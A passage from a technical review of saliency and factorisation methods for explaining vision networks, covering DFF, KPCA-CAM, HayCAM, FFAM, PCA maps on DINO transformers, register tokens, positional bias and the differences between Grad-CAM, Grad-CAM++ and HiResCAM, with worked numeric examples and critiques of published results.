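One pattern covered most of the gymnast's body. With k = 2, one pattern covered her midsection and the other her limbs. With k = 3, her arms and legs separated, and with k = 4, a new pattern marked the beam. The patterns followed her limbs through different poses. The elephants split similarly into head, back, torso and legs.

The measured overlaps are lower than the pictures suggest. With k = 4, the pattern for the gymnast's legs overlapped the true outline by 37 per cent and the one for the elephants' legs by 16 per cent. A coarse grid reduces the overlap most for small parts. DFF finds the regions by itself, but a person still has to identify them. The software used hand-drawn outlines to name the patterns, giving each one the name of every part it covered by more than half.

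Collins and colleagues tested deep feature factorisation (DFF) on PASCAL-Part, a dataset with outlines of body parts. They named three patterns for cows and three for horses after looking at only five of about 140 images. For cows' heads, DFF's overlap with the outlines was 40.5 per cent, or 45.2 with edge refinement, compared with 41.6 for a method trained on hand-drawn parts. For horses' heads, DFF reached only 28.9 per cent, compared with 47.2 for the trained method.

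DFF scored 42.9 with k = 1 on the VOC 2007 box test, slightly above the five earlier methods in the comparison. The comparison did not include DDT, which scored 46.9 on the same dataset. The difference may come from centring, since DDT subtracts the mean and DFF does not, or from the different thresholds the two methods use.

*Interpretability of Automatic Infectious Disease Classification Analysis with Concept Discovery* (Sizikova, Vendrow and colleagues, 2022) extends DFF to use image labels. In this report's notation, the method minimises ‖A − HW‖² + λ‖Y − HB‖². The added term, weighted by λ, favours patterns from which a linear classifier B can predict the labels Y. Every position receives the label of its whole image, so even empty background in a tuberculosis X-ray is labelled "tuberculosis".

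Sizikova and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 network that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays and asked for three patterns. One covered the upper lungs, where tuberculosis is most common, another the lower and central chest, and the third the area outside the lungs. They find this reassuring because doctors look in the same places. But chest X-rays all have much the same layout, and pooling finds what images share, so a pattern for the upper lungs could appear in both sick and healthy patients without affecting the diagnosis. They show only example pictures and do not score the patterns against outlined lesions or the network's output.

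### New decompositions of a single image

KPCA-CAM follows Eigen-CAM's method but replaces PCA with kernel PCA, which can capture non-linear relationships between data points. In *KPCA-CAM*, Karmani, Sivakaran and colleagues (2024) argue that a weighted sum of channels may miss some of the structure because a network's layers are non-linear.

The method starts with a kernel matrix K, which has one row and one column for every position (196 of each for VGG-16). Each entry measures how similar the activation vectors at two positions are. The map is K multiplied by its first eigenvector. If the similarity is the plain dot product, then K = AAᵀ, its first eigenvector is u₁, and the map is σ₁²u₁, which is the same as the uncentred Eigen-CAM map after rescaling. The method therefore differs from uncentred Eigen-CAM only in its choice of kernel.

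Karmani and colleagues try two kernels. One is the sigmoid kernel, tanh(γ x·y + r), where x·y is the dot product, r is an offset and γ is 0.1. Because tanh levels off at 1, increasing an already strong activation adds almost nothing, which evens out the map. With r = 0, the cat's brightness in the fur channel example rises from 41 to 59 per cent of the dog's.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) with γ = 0.001, measures how similar two vectors are, regardless of how strong they are. Two empty positions get a similarity of 1, as do two positions on a dog with identical vectors, so a large plain background can dominate the first eigenvector.

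They tested both versions on 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs. In the box test, they kept map values above 15 per cent of the maximum and counted boxes that overlapped the true one by at least half. In the output test, they blurred the quarter of the image that the map ranked highest and measured how much the network's confidence in its class changed. A larger fall means the region mattered more.

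| Method | Boxes, VGG-16 | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, DenseNet-161 | Confidence, VGG-16 | Confidence, ResNet-50 | Confidence, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.94 | 69.54 | 61.49 | −55.37 | −46.78 | −37.10 |
| Eigen-CAM | 28.32 | 55.08 | 39.80 | −54.84 | −44.18 | −33.67 |
| KPCA-CAM, sigmoid | 72.46 | 72.35 | 69.27 | −55.05 | −44.21 | −32.30 |
| KPCA-CAM, RBF | 63.48 | 63.95 | 58.13 | −54.41 | −37.55 | −26.88 |

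Replacing Eigen-CAM's linear projection with the sigmoid kernel improved the boxes by 17 to 44 points. Scores on the output test barely changed on two networks and got slightly worse on the third. One likely reason is that the output test uses only how a map ranks the pixels, while the box depends on their values. A kernel that brightens the dim parts of an object can push them over the 15 per cent threshold and enlarge the box without changing which pixels rank highest.

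The size of the box gain is also uncertain, partly because Eigen-CAM's maps are tight and a lower threshold might have suited them better. Karmani and colleagues cite pytorch-grad-cam, and if their Eigen-CAM maps came from a version that centres the activations, some of the failures may be sign errors. Their scores also seem to cover only correctly classified images, because the scores fall slightly when they include images whose true class was among the top five guesses. If the denominator were fixed, including more images could not lower the score. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those from papers that count misclassified images as failures.

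*HayCAM* (Ornek and Ceylan, 2022) uses the classifier's weights to combine several principal components into a map. Ornek and Ceylan trained a ResNet-18 network to tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing a face mask. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. They reduce these channels to 19 components with PCA because, they argue, using all 512 scatters the map and using a single component loses information about the class.

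Each principal component is a mix of all 512 filters, although Ornek and Ceylan describe this step as selecting the 19 important ones. The reduction is also smaller than it sounds, because a centred matrix with 49 rows has at most 48 components with any variance, so the method keeps 19 of a possible 48. The classifier has weights only for channels, and the paper does not fully explain how it matches them to components. If it projects the weights onto the components, HayCAM is an ordinary class activation map with the lower-variance components removed.

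On 160 test images with hand-drawn boxes, the average overlap was 0.349 for HayCAM, 0.339 for Eigen-CAM, 0.247 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.192 for Grad-CAM. HayCAM's improvement over Eigen-CAM is only 0.01, and the published scores give reasons to question it. The paper lists results for 21 of the images, and HayCAM beats Eigen-CAM on every one, by 0.047 on average. If the overall averages are right, the gain on the other 139 images must average below 0.005. Two of the listed images have the same scores as each other for the other three methods but different scores for HayCAM, and the discussion gives Grad-CAM's average as 0.169 instead of 0.192. Ornek and Ceylan did not test HayCAM by removing pixels and tracking the network's output.

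Another approach sorts the channels into groups. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) uses K-means, which puts each feature map in the group whose average it most resembles, or spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between pairs of maps. It then weights and combines the groups without using gradients. Collins and colleagues describe an older method, by Le and colleagues, that clusters channels by their strongest responses in each image and produces a single heat map. It scored 42.0 on VOC 2007, close to DFF's 42.9, but a single map cannot separate an object's parts.

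In their review, Eshghi and colleagues group *Cluster-CAM* with Eigen-CAM as gradient-free methods. They list GFR-CAM, another recent method, among those that aim for finer spatial detail, and note that such methods can amplify noise if their link to a class is weak. According to the review, the GFR-CAM comparison used ADCC, a score that combines the map's coherence and complexity with the confidence the model loses when only the highlighted region remains. The comparison therefore mainly tests the maps against the model's behaviour rather than against bounding boxes.

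### Factorisation in a 3D detector

*FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies non-negative factorisation to detectors for self-driving cars. These networks take in a cloud of points measured by laser (lidar) and draw 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The activation matrix has one row for each voxel, a small cube of space, instead of one for each cell of a flat grid.

FFAM factorises this matrix into 64 patterns and adds up all the columns of H, on the assumption that places with useful evidence activate many patterns at once. The sum depends on how the software scales H and W, because doubling a column of H and halving the matching row of W leaves their product unchanged. The resulting map covers the whole scene. To explain one detected car, FFAM multiplies this map by the size of the gradients of that car's detection at each voxel. It then spreads the voxel values over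 the individual laser points.

On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, FFAM did better than three other methods on every measure. Liu and colleagues deleted points from most to least important on the map and measured how well the detected box still matched the true box. The average match was 0.071, compared with 0.134 for the next best method (lower is better). The overlap between the map and the points on the true object was 0.391, compared with 0.179.

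FFAM has several ingredients, so these gains do not all belong to the factorisation. Liu and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time:

| Version | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap with object | Brightest point on object | Brightness on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | 0.082 | 0.909 | 0.252 | 0.933 | 0.567 |
| With spreading to points | 0.076 | 0.906 | 0.335 | 0.957 | 0.563 |
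| With factorisation as well | 0.071 | 0.907 | 0.391 | 0.991 | 0.664 |

Factorisation changed the two output tests by only 0.005 and 0.001. It did more to concentrate the map on the object, but the overlap improved only with 64 patterns, rising from 0.335 without factorisation to 0.391. With 8, 16, 32 or 128 patterns, it fell to between 0.306 and 0.315. Nothing in the method explains why 64 should stand out, and without repeated runs the peak could be due to chance. The other two measures of location improved at every setting.

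### Choosing the rank, the kernel and the images

Changing the number of patterns, k, affects PCA and NMF differently. PCA's components come in a fixed order, so adding a fourth leaves the first three unchanged. NMF recomputes all its patterns for each k, and the new ones don't have to be subdivisions of the old. They often were, as with the gymnast, and this is a finding about the network's features.

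Collins and colleagues found the best match with labelled parts at k between 3 and 5, but this partly reflects how finely people had labelled the parts. For motorbikes, k = 3 gave separate patterns for the top and bottom of the wheels, which the labels do not distinguish. With k = 4, a pattern for people appeared, because 60 per cent of the motorbike photographs contain a person. The scores also varied with NMF's starting values and were clearly lower for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks. A pattern that recurs across several runs and when k changes by one is safer to interpret than one that appears only once.

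Unlike Eigen-CAM, a kernel method produces a map that depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation in the fur example triples, the Eigen-CAM map stays the same after rescaling, with the cat at 41 per cent of the dog's brightness. With the sigmoid kernel, the cat goes from 59 per cent to almost 100, because nearly all the similarities have reached their maximum of 1. A value of γ that suits one layer may therefore produce a map with little contrast on another. The KPCA-CAM experiments used one γ per kernel for all three networks, so the RBF version's weaker scores may be due as much to that setting as to the kernel.

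The image set determines which object a pooled map shows. In the DDT example, the image with one dog and a larger cat gave a map of the dog because the other three images contained dogs. If those three contained cats instead, the same image would give a map of the cat, even though the network and the image's activations would be unchanged. The map can also highlight anything else that recurs across the set, such as a road under every bicycle or a caption in the corner of every scan.

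The set can be small. Collins and colleagues separated the parts of the Taj Mahal with only five photographs. An analyst can also fit the patterns on one set and apply them to new images by holding W fixed and solving only for the new rows of H, as Sizikova and colleagues do. Each colour then marks the same pattern in every image, but anything in a new photograph that the original set lacked can appear only as a mixture of the old patterns, or not at all.

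## Do principal-component maps work on vision transformers?

Principal-component maps can work very well on vision transformers, but the results depend on how the network was trained. In the DINO models, which Meta trained without labels, the first component often separates the main object from the background. It can also mark a few empty background patches or one side of the picture instead, which doesn't happen in VGG-16.

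### From patches to an activation matrix

A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. DINOv2 uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 patch tokens. In the model's "base" size, each token has 768 numbers. The network also has a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image.

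Each layer updates the tokens by self-attention. It computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A patch token can therefore draw on the whole photograph from the first layer onwards, and may store information about something outside its own patch.

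Stacking the patch tokens, without the class token, gives an activation matrix with 256 rows and 768 columns. The calculations for Eigen-CAM and DDT are the same as before, but the matrix can have negative entries because the tokens do not come straight from a ReLU.

If two dog patches have the values (2, −1) and two background patches have (−1, 1), the first component is about (0.85, −0.53) even without centring, and the map is (2.23, 2.23, −1.38, −1.38). When activations can be positive or negative, skipping the centring no longer determines the map's sign. Using NMF would require removing the negative entries first.

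### The coloured pictures of DINO features

The best-known pictures of this kind come from *DINOv2* (2023) and use PCA twice. The first PCA separates the object from the background, and only patches with a positive first component are kept. A second PCA is then run on the remaining patches from three images of the same category, and its first three components are shown as red, green and blue.

In the published examples, the first step traces the foreground object closely. The second gives matching parts of different animals or vehicles the same colour despite changes in pose and style, even though nobody trained the model to find parts. However, the evidence for the first step is a set of pictures, not a score against hand-drawn outlines.

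Keeping the positive side of the first component works only if the sign is right. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023), which matches points between 3D shapes, keeps the side that agrees with the patches receiving the most attention in the network's last layer. This is a better rule than choosing the side with the larger values, but it fails if the attention is on the wrong thing.

The result also depends on the threshold. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) splits the first component at its median across a set of images, which always marks half of all the patches as foreground, however small the objects are.

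*DINOv3* (2025) projects the features onto three components and tries every combination of signs and colours. Eight sign choices and six colour assignments give 48 versions of each picture, and the paper shows the "visually most compelling one". The choice cannot create a boundary that is missing from the components, but it can make an existing one easier to see. DINOv3's pictures look sharper and less noisy than those of three other models on the same 80 × 60 grid.

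Cropping can change the components. *DINO-Tok* (2025) found that the most important channel in the PCA of a photograph containing a ruler depended on the crop. It was channel 755 in crops that kept the ruler and enough of its surroundings, but channel 616 in a crop around an eye and channel 219 in a crop around a finger. A close-up can therefore produce a different map of the same object, even if the network is unchanged.

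These pictures are good evidence that patches from the same object or part have similar features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PCA only projects the tokens, so it cannot create the smooth regions and clear edges.

### Why a clear foreground does not explain a decision

The DINO models have no list of classes, so they make no classification to explain until someone adds a classifier. The ImageNet classifier in *DINOv3* uses only the last layer's class token. The last layer's patch tokens cannot affect its scores, because the layer computes all its tokens in parallel from the previous layer's output. Setting those patch tokens to zero would erase the PCA map without changing the predicted class.

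The map may still highlight patches that mattered in earlier layers, since the same features often persist from layer to layer. Other classifiers also use the average of the patch tokens, so the last layer's patches do affect their output, but the PCA map is still class-agnostic.

Fel and colleagues found that evidence for a class can be stored in tokens outside the object. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few learned patterns, to build a dictionary of 32,000 patterns for DINOv2. They then measured how much each pattern contributed to a linear classifier. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important patterns was active across much of the image but not on the animal.

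The pattern vanished when the animal was removed, so it was not a background detector. A foreground mask would leave out the patches where this evidence is stored. A heat map of the pattern would also mislead, because it would suggest that the classifier relied on the background when the pattern depended on the animal.

### Splitting a graph of patches

Spectral methods also use eigenvectors, but they start from the similarities between patches instead of the activation matrix. Two well-known examples are TokenCut, introduced in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (2022), and the method that Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) describe in *Deep Spectral Methods*. The basic procedure has five steps:

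1. Measure the similarity of every pair of patch tokens, for example by the cosine of the angle between them.
2. Treat the patches as points in a graph and enter the similarities in a table W as the strengths of their connections. TokenCut uses a threshold to decide which connections are strong.
3. Add up each row of W and put the totals on the diagonal of a second table, D. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − W.
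4. Solve Ly = λDy and take the solution y with the second-smallest λ. The smallest λ is zero, and its solution has the same value at every patch.
5. Split the patches into two groups according to their values in y, and decide which group is the object.

The fourth step approximates a normalised cut, a split that breaks few strong connections without cutting off a tiny group. Suppose there are two dog patches and three grass patches, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.1 between them. Then y is (1, 1, −0.48, −0.48, −0.48), which separates the dog from the grass.

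Making the grass activations ten times stronger would not change this result, because the cosine does not depend on a token's length. In uncentred PCA, the grass would dominate the first component. But the sign of y is also arbitrary, so the method still needs a rule for deciding which sign marks the object.

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues found that these eigenvectors already divide an image into meaningful segments, and reported better results than earlier unsupervised methods. The competing paper *TokenCut* (2022), a longer version of the original that adds video, notes that the Melas-Kyriazi method also uses colour similarity and describes it as less able to detect large objects.

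The 2025 paper DINOv3 tested TokenCut on both old and new networks. The table gives the percentage of images with a correctly placed box, judged by overlap, as for DDT. COCO-20k is a set of about 20,000 everyday photographs.

| Network | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO-20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | 61.1 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| DINO, base | 60.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 45.4 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 66.1 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
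| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | 26.1 | 29.7 | 20.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 18.6 |

SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, does far worse than the DINO models, although it is a strong classifier. Web-DINO, a larger version of DINO trained by another group, is not much better than SigLIP 2, so neither size nor training without labels is enough for good localisation. DINOv3 beats the small original DINO by only 5 points on VOC 2007, despite being hundreds of times larger.

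The comparison probably understates the original DINO's performance. TokenCut's best results with DINO came from the keys of the last attention layer, but the DINOv3 paper used the output features for every network. It also searched for the best similarity threshold, so the scores may be higher than a user without labelled boxes could expect. DDT's 46.9 on VOC 2007 is not directly comparable, because DDT must find an object of one given category.

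*INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) groups DINOv3's patches into many regions instead of two. It uses one labelled example image to choose the regions that belong to the object, so there is no need to guess which part is the foreground. This beat earlier methods by an average of 7.5 points of overlap, without further training.

### A few tokens with very large values

DINOv2 scores below the original DINO, though it is better at many other tasks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the problem to a few patch tokens with about ten times the usual norm. In the largest DINOv2 model, these outliers made up 2.37 per cent of tokens. They mostly appeared in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

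The outliers had lost much of the information about their own patch. A linear model could identify a normal token's position 41.7 per cent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 per cent. The outliers held more information about the whole image than normal tokens did. A classifier given a single token identified aircraft types correctly 79.1 per cent of the time when the token was an outlier and 17.1 per cent when it was normal. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store global information.

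A few high-norm tokens can dominate a principal-component map. Suppose 5 of 256 tokens have a norm of 10 and the rest have a norm of 1. The five contribute 500 to the total squared norm, and the other 251 contribute 251. If the five point in roughly the same direction, the uncentred first component will align with that direction, and the map will show five bright dots. Centring won't help much, because the five tokens are also far from the mean.

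Darcet and colleagues solved this problem by training the network with register tokens, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. The network then stores the global information in the registers, and the outliers disappear from the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though the researchers used four in most experiments.

They tested how registers affect object discovery with LOST, another method based on patch similarities. Registers raised the VOC 2007 score of DINOv2 from 35.3 to 55.4 and that of DeiT-III, a network trained with labels, from 11.7 to 27.1. The score of OpenCLIP, which learned from images and text, fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the original DINO, which had no such outliers and reached 61.9. The DINOv2 model in the TokenCut comparison already had registers, so these outliers cannot explain its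 remaining deficit either.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues removed the outliers without retraining. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP had consistently high activations at the outlier positions. Since the same few neurons produce all the outliers, the outliers plausibly share a direction, as assumed in the arithmetic above.

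Their method adds one blank token to the input. For each of the neurons responsible for the large values, it copies the highest activation to the blank token and sets the activations at all other positions to zero. The large values then appear outside the image. The method moves these values instead of deleting them because the network uses them. When Jiang and colleagues deleted them, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20 per cent.

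On VOC 2007, the extra token raised DINOv2's LOST score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score barely changed, from 30.8 to 30.9. The likely reason, which Darcet and colleagues had already found, is that LOST used OpenCLIP's attention values, and the step that computes these values seems to filter out the outliers. A map made from a network's values can therefore be clean even when one made from its keys is spotted.

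Outliers are also more common than the first study suggested. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. They point out that a bright spot in an attention map is not always a token with a large norm. In one DINOv2 model, a patch dominated the attention map but did not stand out in the map of norms.

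Anyone making a PCA map can first check for outliers by displaying the norm of each patch token. Scaling every token to length 1 before the PCA reduces the five outliers' share of the squared activation from two-thirds to 2 per cent. Scaling doesn't restore the local information the outliers have lost, so they may still appear as odd spots.

### Position in the components

Self-attention ignores the order of the patches, so transformers need a positional encoding to represent where each patch is. DINOv2 adds a learned vector to each patch token before the first layer. DINOv3 instead rotates the queries and keys in every layer, so that attention depends on the distance between patches. With either method, information about position can remain in the final tokens and appear in a map.

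Fel and colleagues tested whether position explains the smooth appearance of DINOv2's PCA pictures. They trained linear decoders to recover each patch's location from its token. The decoders could recover the exact location up to layer 8, but by the final layers only two dimensions of positional information remained, roughly horizontal and vertical. On average, position matched the third to fifth components of an image rather than the first two. The pictures also stayed smooth after the researchers removed the positional directions.

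This supports reading DINOv2's first component as image content, at least in ordinary photographs. The third component is less safe to read this way. If a map shows it in blue, a gradual change in blue from left to right may reflect the patches' positions rather than a difference between parts of the object.

Position has a stronger effect in DINOv3. Cuttano and colleagues found that patches on the left of one image tend to match patches on the left of an unrelated image, especially where there is little content. They suspect the cause is Gram anchoring, a part of DINOv3's training that keeps the similarities between patches stable, but they did not test this.

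To remove the effect, they pass an image of random noise through the network and compute the singular value decomposition of its patch tokens, UΣVᵀ. Noise contains no objects, so the strongest directions mostly reflect position. They collect the first few columns of V in a matrix B and replace the tokens F of a real image with F(I − BBᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts each token's projection onto the positional directions. The correction improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage points. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same correction, computed once for all images and datasets.

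Cuttano and colleagues apply the correction only when they compare different images. Within one image they keep the original tokens, because position helps group neighbouring patches. By the same reasoning, the correction should be more useful for components fitted to several images together than for components fitted to a single image.

*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly network features encode position, using microscope images of materials, which look much the same throughout. A linear model could use DINOv2's features to explain at least 80 per cent of the variation in simple positional gradients, such as one from left to right. Some individual channels were almost pure gradients, whatever the image showed. Such channels appeared in the DINO models and in another network trained without labels, but not in the networks trained with labels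 or text.

Cuttano and colleagues describe the bias as much weaker in DINOv2 than in DINOv3. This need not conflict with the result above, because the two studies measured different things. A linear model can recover position from a direction with little variance, while a similarity or a first principal component depends mainly on high-variance directions.

The type of image matters for the same reason. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the difference between dog and grass creates most of the variance. A clear sky or an even material has little variation in content, so the first component can capture position instead. The choice of layer can make this worse. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which uses DINOv3 to help operate an electron microscope, found a stronger positional pattern in later layers across 45 images.

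A simple check for positional bias is to mirror the photograph and recompute the map. An object's highlight should move to the other side, while a left-to-right gradient caused by position should stay where it was, apart from a possible change of sign. The check misses positional patterns centred in the image, because mirroring leaves them unchanged. Pawlowsky and colleagues note the same weakness in an earlier attempt to remove positional bias by averaging over flips and rotations. A map of a blank or noise image can reveal these patterns, because the image has no object to produce them.

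## How do gradient-based maps differ?

Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM both multiply each feature map by a weight and add up the results. Grad-CAM's weights measure how strongly each channel affects a chosen class score, while Eigen-CAM's come from the activations alone. The two methods can therefore highlight different objects in the same photograph. When they disagree, Grad-CAM's map better reflects the class score, but it matches the score exactly only if the classifier head is simple enough.

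### How each method chooses its weights

Eshghi and colleagues give the general form of these maps, which in simplified notation is:

map = Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the feature map of channel k and αₖ is its weight. Most class-specific methods then set negative values to zero to keep only evidence for the class.

In class activation mapping (CAM), αₖ is the classifier's own weight for channel k and the chosen class. This requires a head that averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer. VGG-16 has a different head, so Zhou and colleagues replaced it and trained the altered network further on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. The resulting maps explain the altered network, not the original. After the change, the network's top-ranked class was wrong for 33.4 per cent of the validation images, up from 31.2 per cent.

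Grad-CAM avoids this problem by using gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define the weight of channel k as:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ

Here y is the logit of the chosen class and Z is the number of positions. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ is how much the logit changes per unit of extra activation in channel k at position i. The software computes all the gradients in one backward pass from the logit back through the head. Gradients can be negative, so a channel can count against the class. Grad-CAM removes negative values only after adding up the weighted feature maps.

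Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so a pattern that covers few positions gets a small weight. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 80 positions and three feature maps, which detect parts of the target at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The activations and gradients are 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern is 13 per cent as bright as the largest.

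Grad-CAM++ reduces this gap. For heads made of linear and ReLU layers, its weights simplify to the following, apart from a factor that is the same for every channel:

αₖ = Σᵢ ReLU(gₖᵢ) / (2 + gₖᵢ·Sₖ)

Here gₖᵢ is the gradient of the logit and Sₖ is the channel's total activation. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, and the smallest pattern is 57 per cent as bright as the largest. The final formula brings the weights closer together but does not make them equal, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce the method as a way to give all three patterns equal weight.

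The ReLU in this formula discards negative gradients before the feature maps are summed, which can brighten the wrong object. In the earlier example with a dog, a cat and a shared fur channel, suppose the cat logit weights the average dog, cat and fur activations by −0.5, 1 and 0.5. Grad-CAM gives −0.125 at each dog position and 0.75 at the cat, then removes the negative values, leaving only the cat. Grad-CAM++ ignores the dog channel, so it shows the dog at 31 per cent of the cat's brightness, even though the dog positions lower the cat's score overall. Muhammad and Yeasin criticise both methods for using only positive gradients, but only Grad-CAM++ does this.

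Two other methods measure the effect on the class score differently. Input gradients show how the class score would change with each pixel. These maps are detailed but look like white noise, as Draelos and Carin (2020) explain in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. In practice, they therefore do little to distinguish one class from another. Score-CAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduce in *Score-CAM*, needs no gradients. It enlarges each feature map, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, which darkens the areas where the channel is inactive. It then runs the masked photograph through the network and bases the channel's weight on the resulting class score. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this takes 512 extra passes.

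In Eigen-CAM, αₖ is the kth entry of v₁, the first principal component.

### The four-position example with a classifier head

The original four-position image had the rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) for the two dog positions, (0, 2) for the cat position and (0, 0) for the empty one. Suppose the head averages each channel over the four positions, which gives 1.5 for the dog channel and 0.5 for the cat channel, and then weights these averages by (0.2, 0) for the dog logit and (0, 1) for the cat logit. The logits are then 0.3 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat", so the model answers "cat".

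Adding 1 to the cat channel at any one position raises the channel's average, and so the cat logit, by 0.25. The dog channel has no effect on the cat logit. Grad-CAM's weights for "cat" are therefore 0 for the dog channel and 0.25 for the cat channel, and its map is (0, 0, 0.5, 0). The values on this map add up to the cat logit.

| Map | Dog | Dog | Cat | Empty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
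| Grad-CAM for "dog" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Grad-CAM for "cat" minus "dog", before removing negatives | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Eigen-CAM, uncentred | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Eigen-CAM highlights the dog, but setting the activations at both dog positions to zero leaves the cat logit at 0.5, and the model still predicts "cat". Setting the activations at the cat position to zero instead lowers the cat logit to 0, and the model predicts "dog".

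The dog still affects the model's confidence. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, point out that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Removing the dog increases the cat's lead from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises its probability from 55 to 62 per cent. Grad-CAM can show this effect if the user applies it to the difference between the two logits, as in the third row of the table. The dog positions are then negative because they count against "cat". Eigen-CAM highlights the same positions but cannot show whether they count for or against the answer.

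The choice of comparison can change the map on real networks. Piland and colleagues computed maps for 5,000 ImageNet photographs on each of four networks. When they subtracted the average of the other 999 logits, the maps were almost identical to ordinary Grad-CAM maps, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they subtracted only the highest of those logits, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.09. An ordinary Grad-CAM map for "husky" may therefore be a poor explanation of why the network scored "husky" above the next most likely breed.

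Selvaraju and colleagues propose reversing the sign of every gradient as another way to see the evidence against a class. The map then highlights regions that lower the class score. Removing those regions should make the network more confident in the class.

### When averaging gradients misplaces evidence

Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from scale, when the head averages each feature map and then applies one linear layer, as in ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. Every position counts equally towards the average, so the gradient for a feature map is the same at every position and equals the classifier's weight for that feature map divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, which loses no information because they are identical. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the map's value at each position is therefore that position's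 exact contribution to the logit, excluding the bias, a constant that the classifier adds for each class.

This guarantee fails if the head skips the averaging and gives every position its own weight. Suppose an image has two cats, and the cat channel's activations are (0, 0, 2, 2). The cat logit weights this channel by (0, 0, 1, 0), so it equals 2 and depends entirely on the first cat. These weights are also the gradients, and their average is 0.25. Grad-CAM's map is therefore (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which makes both cats equally bright although the second contributes nothing to the logit.

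If the channel's weights are changed to (−1, −1, 1, 0), the logit is still 2, because the cat channel is inactive at the first two positions. But the average gradient is now −0.25, which makes the cats' values negative, so Grad-CAM sets them to zero and returns a blank map. The weights at positions with no cat have removed the cat that produced the whole score from the map.

HiResCAM, the method proposed by Draelos and Carin, solves this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

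map = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖ) ⊙ Aₖ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In both versions of the two-cat example, the map is (0, 0, 2, 0). If the network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into one linear layer, the values on a HiResCAM map add up to the logit minus the bias.

Averaging also explains why Grad-CAM highlighted the second animal in the dead zone that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built into their network. The gradients there were zero, so HiResCAM would have multiplied the activations by zero, but Grad-CAM multiplied them by a weight averaged over the whole grid.

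To measure Grad-CAM's error, Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that they ended in one linear layer without averaging. They then compared the maps with each position's true contribution to the class score. HiResCAM's error was zero for every class, as its formula guarantees. Grad-CAM had some error for every class, and on the ResNet its error was almost five times as large for aeroplanes as for sofas.

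Most people would probably not notice these errors. In the same study, online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map larger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For sofas, they found Grad-CAM more focused in 80 per cent of judgements and HiResCAM in 13 per cent. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the places the model used, so it happens to cover more of the object.

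This spreading can be misleading in medical images. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, making it appear that the network had relied on the wrong part of the body.

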